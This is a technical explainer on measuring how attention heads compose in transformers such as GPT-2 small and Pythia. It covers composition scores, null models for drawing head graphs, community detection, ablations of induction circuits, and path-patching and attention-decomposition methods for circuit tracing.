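The key term contains the product W_QK^b W_OV^a, which is RW for K-composition. The query term is a single number, so we can transpose it without changing its value. This gives y_j^T (W_QK^b)^T W_OV^a u_i, and the matrix in the middle is RW for Q-composition. For V-composition, the product is W_OV^b W_OV^a, as before.

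The norm of each product indicates how large its term tends to be. If the 768 numbers in u_j were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared length of RWu_j would equal ‖RW‖².

The term with head a on both sides doesn't need its own score. Wang proved that the term, normalised the same way, can't exceed either the Q- or the K-composition score. Across all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, it was never more than 0.35 times the smaller of the two.

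### The score as an average of squared cosines

The score is easier to understand if we break both matrices into simpler pieces with the singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix as a sum of channels. Each channel reads the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and writes the result in another direction. The channels' input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are their output directions. In GPT-2 small, a head's OV and QK matrices have 64 channels each.

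Let σ_k be the reader's singular values and s_ℓ the writer's, and let θ_kℓ be the angle between the reader's k-th input direction and the writer's ℓ-th output direction. In matrix form, R = UΣV^T and W = ASB^T, so

RW = U (Σ V^T A S) B^T.

The columns of U and B are at right angles and have length 1, so these two matrices don't affect the Frobenius norm. The entry in row k and column ℓ of the part in brackets is σ_k cos θ_kℓ s_ℓ. We square these entries, add them up and divide by ‖R‖² ‖W‖². Since the squared norm of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, the result is

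C² = Σ_k Σ_ℓ p_k q_ℓ cos² θ_kℓ,

where p_k = σ_k² / Σσ² is the k-th channel's share of the reader's total and q_ℓ = s_ℓ² / Σs² is the ℓ-th channel's share of the writer's. Both sets of shares add up to one, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high only if the directions in which the writer writes most strongly are close to those the reader amplifies most.

For example, suppose the stream has only three dimensions. The writer writes along the first axis with singular value 3 and along the second with singular value 1, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1. One reader reads the first axis with singular value 2 and the third with singular value 1, so its shares are 0.8 and 0.2. It has only the first axis in common with the writer, so C² = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and C = 0.85. Another reader has the same singular values but reads the second axis instead of the first, so C² = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08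 and C = 0.28. Each reader has one axis in common with the writer, so the projection kernel, which doesn't depend on singular values, would give both the same score.

In K-composition, the singular values of W_QK also depend on the query side. A key-side direction gets a large weight in the score only if the head's queries can match it strongly. This is a reason to use W_QK in the score instead of W_K alone.

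Wang showed that a score of 1 requires both matrices to have a single channel and the two directions to coincide, so two ordinary heads can match perfectly and still score below 1. If two heads each had 64 equal singular values and used the same 64 directions, C² would be 1/64 and C would be 0.125. Two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small would score about 0.036. The raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a chance level for comparison.

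The calculation takes little compute because researchers can keep each matrix as a product of its narrow factors, which avoids multiplying two 768-by-768 matrices for every pair. Wang scored every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, along with hundreds of millions of pairs involving individual MLP neurons, in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

### The two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues introduced the score to find which heads worked together in a two-layer model without MLPs. They calculated all three versions for every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head, then subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shape. Only K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads stood out.

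This is the diagram the bug affected. The researchers' software reordered a chain of matrices to speed up the calculation, for instance by moving the first matrix to the end. This leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but changes the Frobenius norm. As a result, the software measured whether an induction head builds its queries from the same part of the stream that the previous-token head writes to. An induction head has to compare the current token with the one the previous-token head recorded, so this accidental measure picked out induction especially well and filtered out other kinds of composition.

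The main conclusion still holds in the corrected diagram, where K-composition with the previous-token head is important. But the model has more composition overall than it first seemed to, when there appeared to be almost none apart from this. Two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which could help them match a longer stretch of text than a single token.

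Squaring removes the sign, so the score can't show whether the earlier head's output raises or lowers the later head's attention. A previous-token head could have a high K-composition score even with a head that avoids repeated tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the eigenvalues of the matrix that links tokens at the query position to tokens recorded by the previous-token head. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the attention score when it appears on both sides. The eigenvalues for the induction heads were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if these heads match tokens. A high composition score doesn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, so they are separate evidence for the induction mechanism.

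They also tested V-composition without using the score. They recorded all the attention patterns and ran the model again with those patterns fixed, which preserved the effects of Q- and K-composition. They then stopped second-layer heads from moving anything that first-layer heads had written. The loss hardly changed, so V-composition seems to have mattered little in this model, even with all pairs taken together. They expected it to matter more in larger models.

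### How K-composition develops during training

If composition scores reflect how a circuit is built, they should rise as the circuit forms. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked them in a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. By the end of training, two first-layer heads attended to the previous token and two second-layer heads were induction heads.

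| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | The model learned common short phrases, and the future previous-token and induction heads began to compose |
| 6,500–8,500 | The two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | The two second-layer heads began to attend like induction heads, and the model got better at using earlier text |

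The weights of these heads thus began to align thousands of steps before the induction heads attended to the right tokens. In later stages, the induction heads' K-composition scores with other first-layer heads fell, so the connection became more selective as well as stronger.

Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit's foundations form before any measurable change in attention patterns or outputs. That is slightly too strong, since some first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token between steps 900 and 6,500. They also used composition scores to choose the circuit's previous-token heads, so it is unsurprising that those heads ended up with high scores. The early timing is more informative, but the scores come from one small model.

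### Why the full score fails in GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues found that interacting heads in the indirect-object circuit did not reliably score higher than random ones, which the weighted average helps explain.

Each channel of the writer is itself a matrix of rank one, meaning that everything it writes lies along a single line. We can calculate a composition score C_ℓ between the reader and each of these channels. The score for the whole head is then

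C² = Σ_ℓ q_ℓ C_ℓ².

The full score averages over all 64 channels, so it can hide a single channel that matches the reader very well. Suppose both heads have 64 equal singular values, and one of the writer's directions coincides with one of the reader's while the rest are unrelated. The matching channel scores 0.125 and a typical other channel scores 0.036. The full score is 0.039, barely above the 0.036 expected without a match. Scores of trained heads vary far more than this for other reasons, so the match is easy to miss.

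Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each channel separately. They call the channels components and number them from zero in order of singular value. The score between component 2 of the S-inhibition head L8H6 and the name mover head L9H9 was about five standard deviations above the average for L8H6's components. If the 64 scores followed a normal distribution, we would expect the highest to be only about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had a single dominant component.

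V-composition gave a similar result. Two components of the duplicate-token head L3H0 have much higher composition scores with the main component of L7H9 than the rest do. When Merullo and colleagues ran the model on random tokens with some duplicates inserted, these two components separated the duplicates from the other tokens quite well.

Component scores divide by the component's norm, which cancels the singular value. A direction in which the head hardly writes can therefore score as highly as one in which it writes strongly, so we need to test whether the model relies on a high-scoring component.

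### Removing one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues measured how well the name mover, L9H9, avoids the repeated name. Their inhibition score is L9H9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. In the earlier example, the score is 1 if all of L9H9's attention goes to "Mary", 0 if "Mary" and the first "John" get equal attention, and −1 if all of it goes to the first "John".

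One experiment set a singular value of an S-inhibition head's OV matrix to zero, rebuilt the head's weights and ran the model again. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but it had little effect for L7H3.

Each of these seemingly modest reductions comes from removing only one of 64 components in one of four heads. Keeping only the top-scoring components shows more clearly how much they contribute. When Merullo and colleagues did this, removing the rest of the S-inhibition heads' outputs, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only each head's component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. So a particular later head does not necessarily use the direction in which an earlier head writes most strongly.

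Replacing the output of L8H10 with different multiples of its main component's direction changed which name L9H9 avoided. Scaling the direction one way made L9H9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The component therefore seems to carry a name's position rather than its identity. Other components and random heads did not have this effect.

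Interventions of this kind can mislead, because pushing the stream along a direction may affect the model in ways its normal operation does not. To check, Merullo and colleagues swapped the values along the main components between pairs of closely matched sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average but changed the model's answer to the other name in only 35% of cases. Swapping along a direction that other researchers had optimised for this task gave 111.5% and 45.1%. Merullo and colleagues chose their components from the weights alone and still came fairly close to these figures, so the components are probably a large part of how the model selects the name.

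In Pythia-160m, a model of about the same size, they identified one S-inhibition head, L6H6, which also works mainly through a single component. However, they found the head by path patching, so this result doesn't show that composition scores would have led them to it.

### Narrow and broad connections

The component method did not work on the only K-composition pair that Merullo and colleagues reported, the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5. No component of L4H11 stood out, so the connection apparently doesn't reduce to one or two dimensions.

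The full score does better here, since L4H11 has the highest K-composition score with L5H5 in Wang's map. The two results are consistent if L4H11 passes information through many directions at once. None of its components would then stand out from the others, but the average over all of them would still be high.

The difference probably comes from how much information the heads pass on. One number is enough for an S-inhibition head to indicate which of two names to avoid. A previous-token head needs many dimensions because it has to record which of about 50,000 tokens came before. If this explanation is right, the full score should be better at finding connections that carry a lot of information and component scores better at finding those that carry a simple signal, so a search for unknown connections would need both.

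Merullo and colleagues tried to find connections without running the model by starting with the main component of L7H9 and looking for heads whose components had high scores with it. More of the indirect-object circuit stood out than with the full score. But they judged this by eye, and they already knew that L7H9's component was important, so it isn't clear how well the method would work without that starting point.

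### What the weights leave out

A composition score doesn't depend on how strongly either head acts. If we divided all of head a's output weights by 100, it would have almost no influence on later heads, but its scores with them would stay the same. The score also leaves out the variable scaling in layer normalisation, which shrinks the contribution of an early head's output as the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Two pairs with the same score can therefore interact to different degrees, especially if their later heads are in different layers.

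The score also doesn't account for changes to the earlier head's output before it reaches the later one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by reading information and writing its negative. If one of them acts between heads a and b, it could remove what a wrote before b reads it. The score doesn't include routes from a to b through MLPs either. The two-layer model had no MLPs, which is one reason to be careful about extending its results to GPT-2.

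In models with rotary positions, each distance between query and key has its own version of W_QK, so no single Q- or K-composition score covers them all. Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring W_Q and W_K separately but do not test this. Wang calculates the scores for rotary Pythia models using a QK matrix without the rotation, which strictly applies only when the query and key are at the same position. Leaving out the rotation may not matter much for finding candidate connections, because the model rotates queries and keys after applying W_Q and W_K to the residual stream. The rotation therefore changes how much each direction counts but not which directions the head can read. V-composition is unaffected because the model doesn't rotate values.

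Finally, the Frobenius norm treats all inputs as equally likely. Real residual stream vectors may rarely contain the input that would make the earlier head write in the direction the later head reads, and the later head may have nothing to match that output with. The score also doesn't depend on where the earlier head attends. A previous-token head and a name mover with the same OV matrix would have identical scores with every later head, even though they carry information from different positions.

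It can be hard to work out a head's function from a high composition score. In GPT-2 small, component 0 of L8H3 had the highest score with L9H9 of any component in the earlier layers, but L8H3 is not in the indirect-object circuit, and removing the component lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues found that in ordinary text, L8H3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next. After a verb such as "reading", it gave about 35% of its attention to a suitable noun like "book", compared with 5% for an unsuitable one.

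They suspected that L8H3 passes L9H9 information about which words are relevant enough to copy. Adding a large multiple of the component's direction to the residual stream raised L9H9's attention to the token L8H3 selected only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between texts. The score identified a previously undescribed connection from L8H3 to L9H9, but its function is still uncertain.

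## From scores to a sparse head graph

Scoring every pair of heads in GPT-2 small for all three kinds of composition gives 28,512 scores, three for each of the 9,504 pairs. Hardly any are exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a rule for which scores count as edges, and that rule determines how sparse the head graph is. For this model, published rules give from 60 edges to more than 13,000.

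### Top scores and fixed cut-offs

The simplest rule keeps the k highest scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the top 20 each for queries, keys and values, which makes 60 edges. A diagram of this size is easy to read, but the rule fixes the number of edges in advance, so an untrained model with random weights would also get 60.

A top-k graph also depends on the choice of measure. Over all pairs, Yamagiwa and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 between the composition score and the projection kernel. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is an artefact, because a pair that qualifies on one measure often scores lower on the other. But the top 20 edges come from these pairs, so the two measures can produce quite different graphs.

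A fixed cut-off keeps every score above a chosen value. The number of edges can then differ between models, but we still need a reason for the value. Wang's counts for individual MLP neurons show how much depends on it. For two neurons, the composition score is simply the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. GPT-2 small has 623 million such pairs:

| Cut-off | Pairs above it | Expected for random directions |
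|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 140,927 | 14 |
| 0.23 | 78,861 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 26,100 | almost 0 |
| 0.50 | 2,066 | almost 0 |

Wang uses a cut-off of 0.50, but one based only on chance would be 0.23 and would keep 38 times as many pairs. The same cut-off is also further above chance in some models than in others. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small but 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream is larger, at 4,096 dimensions.

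### Comparing a pair with random rotations

We can base the cut-off on the score two heads would get if their directions were unrelated, instead of choosing it by hand. Wang keeps both heads' singular values and imagines rotating one head's directions at random within the stream. A random direction's squared cosines with 768 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each one averages 1/768. C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, so it also averages 1/768, whatever the singular values are. Taking the square root gives the chance level of 0.036 for C.

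The singular values do affect how much C² varies from one rotation to the next. With p_k and q_ℓ again standing for each channel's share of the reader's and writer's total, Wang's formula for the variance becomes

Var(C²) = 2 (Σp_k² − 1/d)(Σq_ℓ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2)).

A pair's z-score is its C² minus 1/d, divided by the square root of this variance. If both heads had 64 equal singular values, the standard deviation of C² would be about 0.000026, or 2% of the mean. C would then only need to rise from 0.0361 to 0.0368 to reach a z of 2. Real heads have less even singular values, so their C² varies somewhat more, but large z-scores still correspond to small differences in C. One of Wang's examples, L4H7 and L8H10, has a z of 15.7, which corresponds to a C of only about 0.043.

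He calls pairs with a z of 2 or more super-coupled and pairs with a z of −2 or less avoidant. The table gives the percentage of each:

| Model | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In GPT-2 small, 47% of scores are above the upper threshold on average, so this rule would produce about 13,400 edges. Results from the untrained model show that the formula is sound. Training changes the alignment of nearly all pairs of heads, but this doesn't mean that nearly half of them exchange information.

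The rotation treats all 768 dimensions as equally likely, but trained heads may all tend to use some of them more than others. If every head left the same 68 dimensions unused and the heads were otherwise unrelated, the average C² would rise from 1/768 to 1/700. With equal singular values, that increase would give a typical pair a z of about 5.

Heads seem to share directions. Wang measured how much all the heads, together with the embedding and unembedding matrices, use each direction in the stream. From the ten most widely used, he chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Deleting these two from GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of its ability to copy repeated text, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, so it damaged more than copying.

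### Avoidant pairs

In an avoidant pair, the later head reads from directions that are closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's output than chance would produce. The typical effect is modest. The median avoidant pair for V-composition in GPT-2 small has a z of −10, which corresponds to a C of roughly 0.03, compared with 0.036 for an unrelated pair.

V-composition has more avoidant pairs than super-coupled ones in all seven models that Wang mapped. This is consistent with the result from the two-layer model, where blocking V-composition hardly changed the loss. Wang does not explain why V-composition differs so much from the other two kinds.

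Avoidance develops later in training than coupling. After 1,000 steps, 61% of K-composition pairs and 73% of Q-composition pairs in Pythia-160m were super-coupled, and none were avoidant. By the end of training, 27% of K-composition pairs and 16% of Q-composition pairs were avoidant. For V-composition, the avoidant share rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end. Coupling also developed before avoidance in Pythia-2.8B.

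Heads might move apart during training because they interfere with each other, or simply because each one comes to specialise in its own part of the stream. The timing fits both explanations.

### Comparing a pair with other trained pairs

To draw edges, Wang asks whether a pair is exceptional among similar pairs in the same trained model. He sorts scores into groups by kind of composition and by the number of layers between the two heads, which makes 33 groups. Within each group he calculates a robust z-score:

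z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a group has nine pairs, with scores of 0.030, 0.033, 0.035, 0.036, 0.038, 0.040, 0.041, 0.044 and 0.090. The median is 0.038 and the MAD is 0.003, so the denominator is 0.0044 and the top pair has a z of 11.7. With the mean (0.043) and standard deviation (0.018) instead, the same pair would have a z of 2.6, because its high score raises both. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation on GPT-2 small, he lost 61% of his edges.

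The next step converts each z into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary pair would score at least as high. With 9,504 pairs for each kind of composition, keeping everything below 0.05 would let through about 475 ordinary pairs. Wang therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false edges among those it keeps. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. It then finds the last one that is within its limit and keeps that pair and every pair before it. With five invented pairs, the result is:

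| Pair | Robust z | p-value | Limit | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.302 | 0.05 | No |

Pair 4 would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails here. Pair 2 exceeds its own limit but still passes because pair 3 is within its limit.

In GPT-2 small, the procedure keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges (3.7%), and the z threshold is between 2.8 and 3.2. The result doesn't depend much on how Wang measures the spread. When he used the interquartile range instead of the MAD, he got 987 edges, all but one of which were among the 1,051.

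| Rule | Edges in GPT-2 small | Edges in an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for each kind of composition | 60 | 60 |
| Fixed cut-off | Depends on the cut-off | None, if the cut-off is well above 0.036 |
| Rotation null, z of 2 or more | About 13,400 | About 600 |
| Comparison with trained pairs | 1,051 | Few or none expected |

In the 5% limit on false edges, a false edge is an ordinary trained pair that was counted as an edge, and a true edge is a pair whose score is unusually high for its group. Neither term refers to whether the heads communicate. The limit also assumes that ordinary scores follow a normal distribution. Only 28 pairs in GPT-2 small are as far below their group's median as the edges are above theirs. This asymmetry might mean that about a thousand pairs have a special connection, or just that ordinary scores have a long upper tail.

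The rule also guarantees some sparsity, because at least half of each group lies at or below the median and can't qualify. If all heads three layers apart communicated strongly, none of them would stand out. Wang doesn't apply the rule to the token embedding because nearly every head reads from it. The 1,051 edges are therefore unusually strong alignments, and we shouldn't use their number to estimate how many connections the model has.

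### Five communities

To look for groups of heads, Wang ignores edge direction and links two heads if at least one of their three scores passed. A link has more weight if two or three passed. This gives 717 links among 133 heads, and the other 11 heads have none. He then applies the Louvain algorithm, which moves heads between groups to raise the graph's modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if each head kept its number of links but was linked to random heads.

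The algorithm found five communities, with 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. The modularity of this division is 0.283. The 30-head community contains all five heads that Wang identified by their behaviour as induction heads: L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. It also contains the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, but not L10H0. The algorithm is partly random, but these memberships were the same in all ten runs.

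A modularity of 0.283 isn't evidence of communities by itself, because a search for the best split will find one in any graph. Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, estimated how high modularity gets in random graphs:

Q ≈ 0.97 √((1 − f) / (fN)),

where N is the number of nodes and f is the fraction of possible links that are present. For 133 heads and 717 links, f is 0.082 and the formula gives 0.28, almost exactly what Wang found. In their calculation, random graphs also split best into five groups, though four do nearly as well.

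McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, later proved the general pattern behind the formula: a random graph's modularity falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of links per node. *Fast and accurate determination of modularity and its effect size* (Treviño, Nyberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a modularity of 0.313 for a network of adjacent words in *David Copperfield*. This is higher than the modularity of Wang's graph, but still 3.5 standard deviations below the average for random graphs with as many nodes and links.

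The comparison is rough because the formula ignores the weights on the links, the uneven number of links per head and the fact that heads in the same layer are never linked. A better test would shuffle the links while keeping these properties and run the algorithm again, but Wang doesn't report one. His best evidence for real structure is that the groups are fairly stable across runs. Other runs agreed with the first at 0.84 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement. A random graph would probably have many different splits that are almost equally good, so runs on it would agree less.

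Wang also emphasises that each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. This is less informative than it sounds, because 19 heads chosen at random would come from about ten layers on average.

### Distance, hubs and L4H11

Whether heads appear to communicate over long or short distances depends on the null model. The graph's rule compares each pair only with others at the same distance, which removes any general tendency for nearby layers to be more strongly coupled. Under this rule, the share of pairs with a link rises from 6.4% for heads one layer apart to 12.5% for heads eleven layers apart. Measured against random rotations instead, super-coupled pairs are concentrated where heads in layers 2 to 6 write to the next one to three layers.

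Hubs, the heads with many edges, need similar caution. Wang finds that heads in layers 0 and 1 mostly send to many later heads, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive. Some of this follows from their position, because a head in layer 0 has 132 later heads to write to and no earlier ones to read from, and the reverse is true in layer 11.

The map's clearest result is that L4H11 ranks first in K-composition with all five induction heads. It ranked ahead of 59 to 83 other heads each time, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the five results aren't independent, because Yamagiwa and colleagues found that L4H11, like L4H7, has high projection-kernel scores with the keys of many later heads. To know how specific the result is to induction, we would need to count how often L4H11 also ranks first for heads unrelated to induction.

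Wang describes the map as recovering the induction circuit "blind". The scores come from the weights alone, but he found the induction heads by running the model on repeated text. Someone with only the map would see L4H11's edges without knowing which of them belong to induction.

Merullo and colleagues, however, found that the full scores of known pairs in the indirect-object circuit looked like noise. The rotation results help explain why. Merullo and colleagues compared known pairs with random heads from the same trained model, where nearly half of all pairs score well above chance.

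A pair of heads that communicates through a single direction can score far above chance and still look ordinary for a trained model. In the earlier example, two heads with 64 equal singular values share one direction and are otherwise unrelated. Their score of 0.039 gives a z of about 8 against random rotations, while the median z among the super-coupled pairs in GPT-2 small is 16 for K-composition and 18 for Q-composition.

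L4H11 stands out because its connection to the induction heads seems to be broad. Wang does not claim similar success for the narrow links between S-inhibition heads and name movers, and stricter selection may even remove such links from the graph.

### Removing the induction community

Wang tested the 30-head community by ablation. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus that on the second. In GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21, so the gain was 12.40. He then fixed the value input of each head in the community at its average, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

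| Heads frozen | Number | Gain removed | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The contrast between 94.7% and 1.9% is much less impressive than it looks. Wang chose this community because it contains the five induction heads, which alone account for 60.8% of the gain, while the random sets contain few or none of the heads already known to matter. He doesn't report a fair control, which would freeze the five induction heads together with 25 random ones. If that also removed about 95% of the gain, we would learn nothing new from the community's boundary.

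The row without the induction heads is better evidence. Freezing the other 25 heads removed 72.9% of the gain, while freezing any of the five matched random sets removed no more than 3.5%. The known induction heads were still working, so their loss can't explain this result. The map seems to have grouped them with heads they depend on.

L4H11 is essential to that result, although freezing it alone removed only 1.9% of the gain. Freezing the other 24 heads removed 13.5%, and freezing all 25 together removed far more than the sum of the two. The 24 may include other heads that record the previous token and can stand in for L4H11. On their own, the 24 are no more important than a random set, since freezing one of the five random sets removed 36.1%. As with the induction heads, the missing control is freezing L4H11 together with 24 random heads.

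Wang concludes that the community contains redundant heads that a search for individual induction heads would miss. Some of these could be weaker induction heads, because he counted only the five that scored highest on behavioural tests. L5H9, for example, is an induction head in the indirect-object circuit but isn't among his five. We could test this by ranking all heads on previous-token and induction behaviour, freezing the top 30, and comparing the damage with that from freezing the map's 30 heads. The map would be more useful than the behavioural tests only if freezing its heads did more damage.

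He repeated the experiment on five other models:

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random heads from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
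| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

Figures above 100% mean that the model did worse on the second block than on the first. GPT-2 medium gives the strongest result. Its five induction heads account for less than 5% of the gain, so they can't explain why removing a community of 47 heads destroys nearly all of it. The community in Pythia-2.8B includes 43% of the model's heads, which is too many to identify a circuit. In GPT-Neo, removing even random heads eliminated most of the gain, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

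A graph of heads also leaves out the MLPs. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they were coupled to the five induction heads and froze the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of them. This removed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Freezing only the top 100 removed less than 1%. The scores therefore identified neurons that matter for copying, but their contribution is spread thinly over hundreds of them.

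Wang says that the map shows only potential connections and that he has tested it on a single ability, copying from earlier text. His ablations, like Xu's, don't test any particular edge between heads. He didn't ablate the other four communities, so it is unknown whether they correspond to anything the model does.

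## Connections used on a particular prompt

To find out which potential connections a model uses on a particular text, researchers can replace what one head sends to another and see what changes. They can also start from a head's attention and work out which earlier outputs produced it.

### Path patching one edge

Take the edge from L7H9, an S-inhibition head, to the queries of L9H9, a name mover. The original sentence is the one about Mary and John, and the comparison sentence has the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name repeats. Path patching takes four runs:

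1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the comparison sentence and save L7H9's output at the final position.
3. Run the original again, but give L7H9 its output from the comparison sentence and hold every other head at its original output. Save the query that L9H9 now computes at the final position.
4. Run the original once more and change only that query. Let everything after it respond as usual, and measure the logit difference.

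We hold the other heads fixed in step 3 because L7H9 could also affect L9H9 through the heads in layer 8. Otherwise, our measurement of this edge would include those indirect effects.

If we ignore the MLPs and the rescaling in layer normalisation, the swap changes L9H9's query by W_Q (o_new − o_orig), where o_new and o_orig are L7H9's outputs on the two sentences. In the earlier invented example, the inhibition signal lowered John's score from 2 to 0, which left 79% of the attention on "Mary". If L7H9 were the only source of that signal, the swap would raise John's score back to 2 and reduce Mary's share to 47%. The real circuit has three other S-inhibition heads that send similar signals, so a small effect from one edge doesn't show that the edge is unused.

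The comparison sentence determines what we can detect, because anything the two sentences have in common cancels out. If we kept all the names and changed only "store" to "park", L7H9's output would hardly change and the edge would look unused. If we made Mary the repeated name, L7H9 would steer L9H9 away from "Mary", and the effect would probably be larger than with three unrelated names.

### Automated searches

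GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible edges between heads, or 32,491 if we include the MLPs, the input and the output. That is too many to examine by hand. ACDC, a method from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards. It removes each edge in turn and restores it if the removal changes the model's predictions by more than a set threshold.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from 2024, estimates the effect of every swap at once:

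effect ≈ (o_new − o_orig)^T g

Here g is the gradient of the task measure with respect to the later component's input. All the edges can be estimated with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly, which can be badly wrong for attention. If a head puts 99% of its attention on one token, a slight change in the scores barely changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, but a full swap might still move the attention elsewhere.

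Newer methods, including Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, give each edge a trainable switch and search for a small set of edges that performs the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) reports that these methods tend to outperform heuristic searches such as ACDC, although ACDC and EAP are still widely used.

### Splitting an attention score into 64 terms

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, need only one run of the model and no comparison sentence. They apply the singular value decomposition to a head's QK matrix, which splits the score, before scaling, into 64 terms:

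x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k^T x_i)(v_k^T x_j)

A term is large and positive only if the query position has a strong component along u_k and the key position has a strong component of the same sign along v_k. To find the terms that matter, the method discards the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if a head had only the eight terms 6, 4, 1.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −2, the method would discard the last six, which add up to −0.5. The remaining two add up to 10, close to the full score of 9.5.

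In GPT-2 small, the rule usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. This is weaker evidence of a simple signal than it seems, because the rule would also keep only about four of 64 random terms with a typical positive total. Stronger evidence is that a head tends to use the same directions on different sentences. L8H6 consistently used about six. The duplicate-token head L3H0 used many, as we would expect from a head that compares whole tokens. L4H11 mostly used one, probably because finding the previous position takes little information. Its broad connection to the induction heads depends on what it writes rather than on what determines where it attends, so the two findings are compatible.

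The next step is to find which earlier heads wrote along the selected directions. If an earlier head adds o to the stream at the query position, its contribution is

c = Σ_k √σ_k (u_k^T o),

where the sum covers only the selected directions. The key side uses v_k instead of u_k. Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total, then repeat the procedure for each of these heads that puts more than half its attention on a single token other than the first.

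With all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to L9H9's query, and the known S-inhibition heads didn't stand out. With only the selected directions, L8H6 stood out most, and L7H3 and L7H9 were also visible.

Franco and Crovella traced 256 sentences back from the three name movers. The most frequent edges linked 21 heads, 11 of which belong to the known circuit, for a precision of 0.52. They report a recall of 0.69, counting only the 16 known heads that could appear in such a trace. Recall would be 0.42 if all 26 known heads were counted. The other ten heads aren't necessarily mistakes, given the doubts about the original list.

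To test an edge, they subtracted what the earlier head had written along the selected directions, either everywhere or only from the later head's input. These changes were tiny. When they changed one head's input, the stream vectors before and after generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999. Removing the signal lowered the logit difference for almost all the edges they tested, and adding a second copy raised it. But for some edges into L9H6, removing the signal from L9H6's input lowered its attention score and improved the model's performance. An edge can therefore help cause a head's attention without helping the model find the right answer.

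### Relative attention

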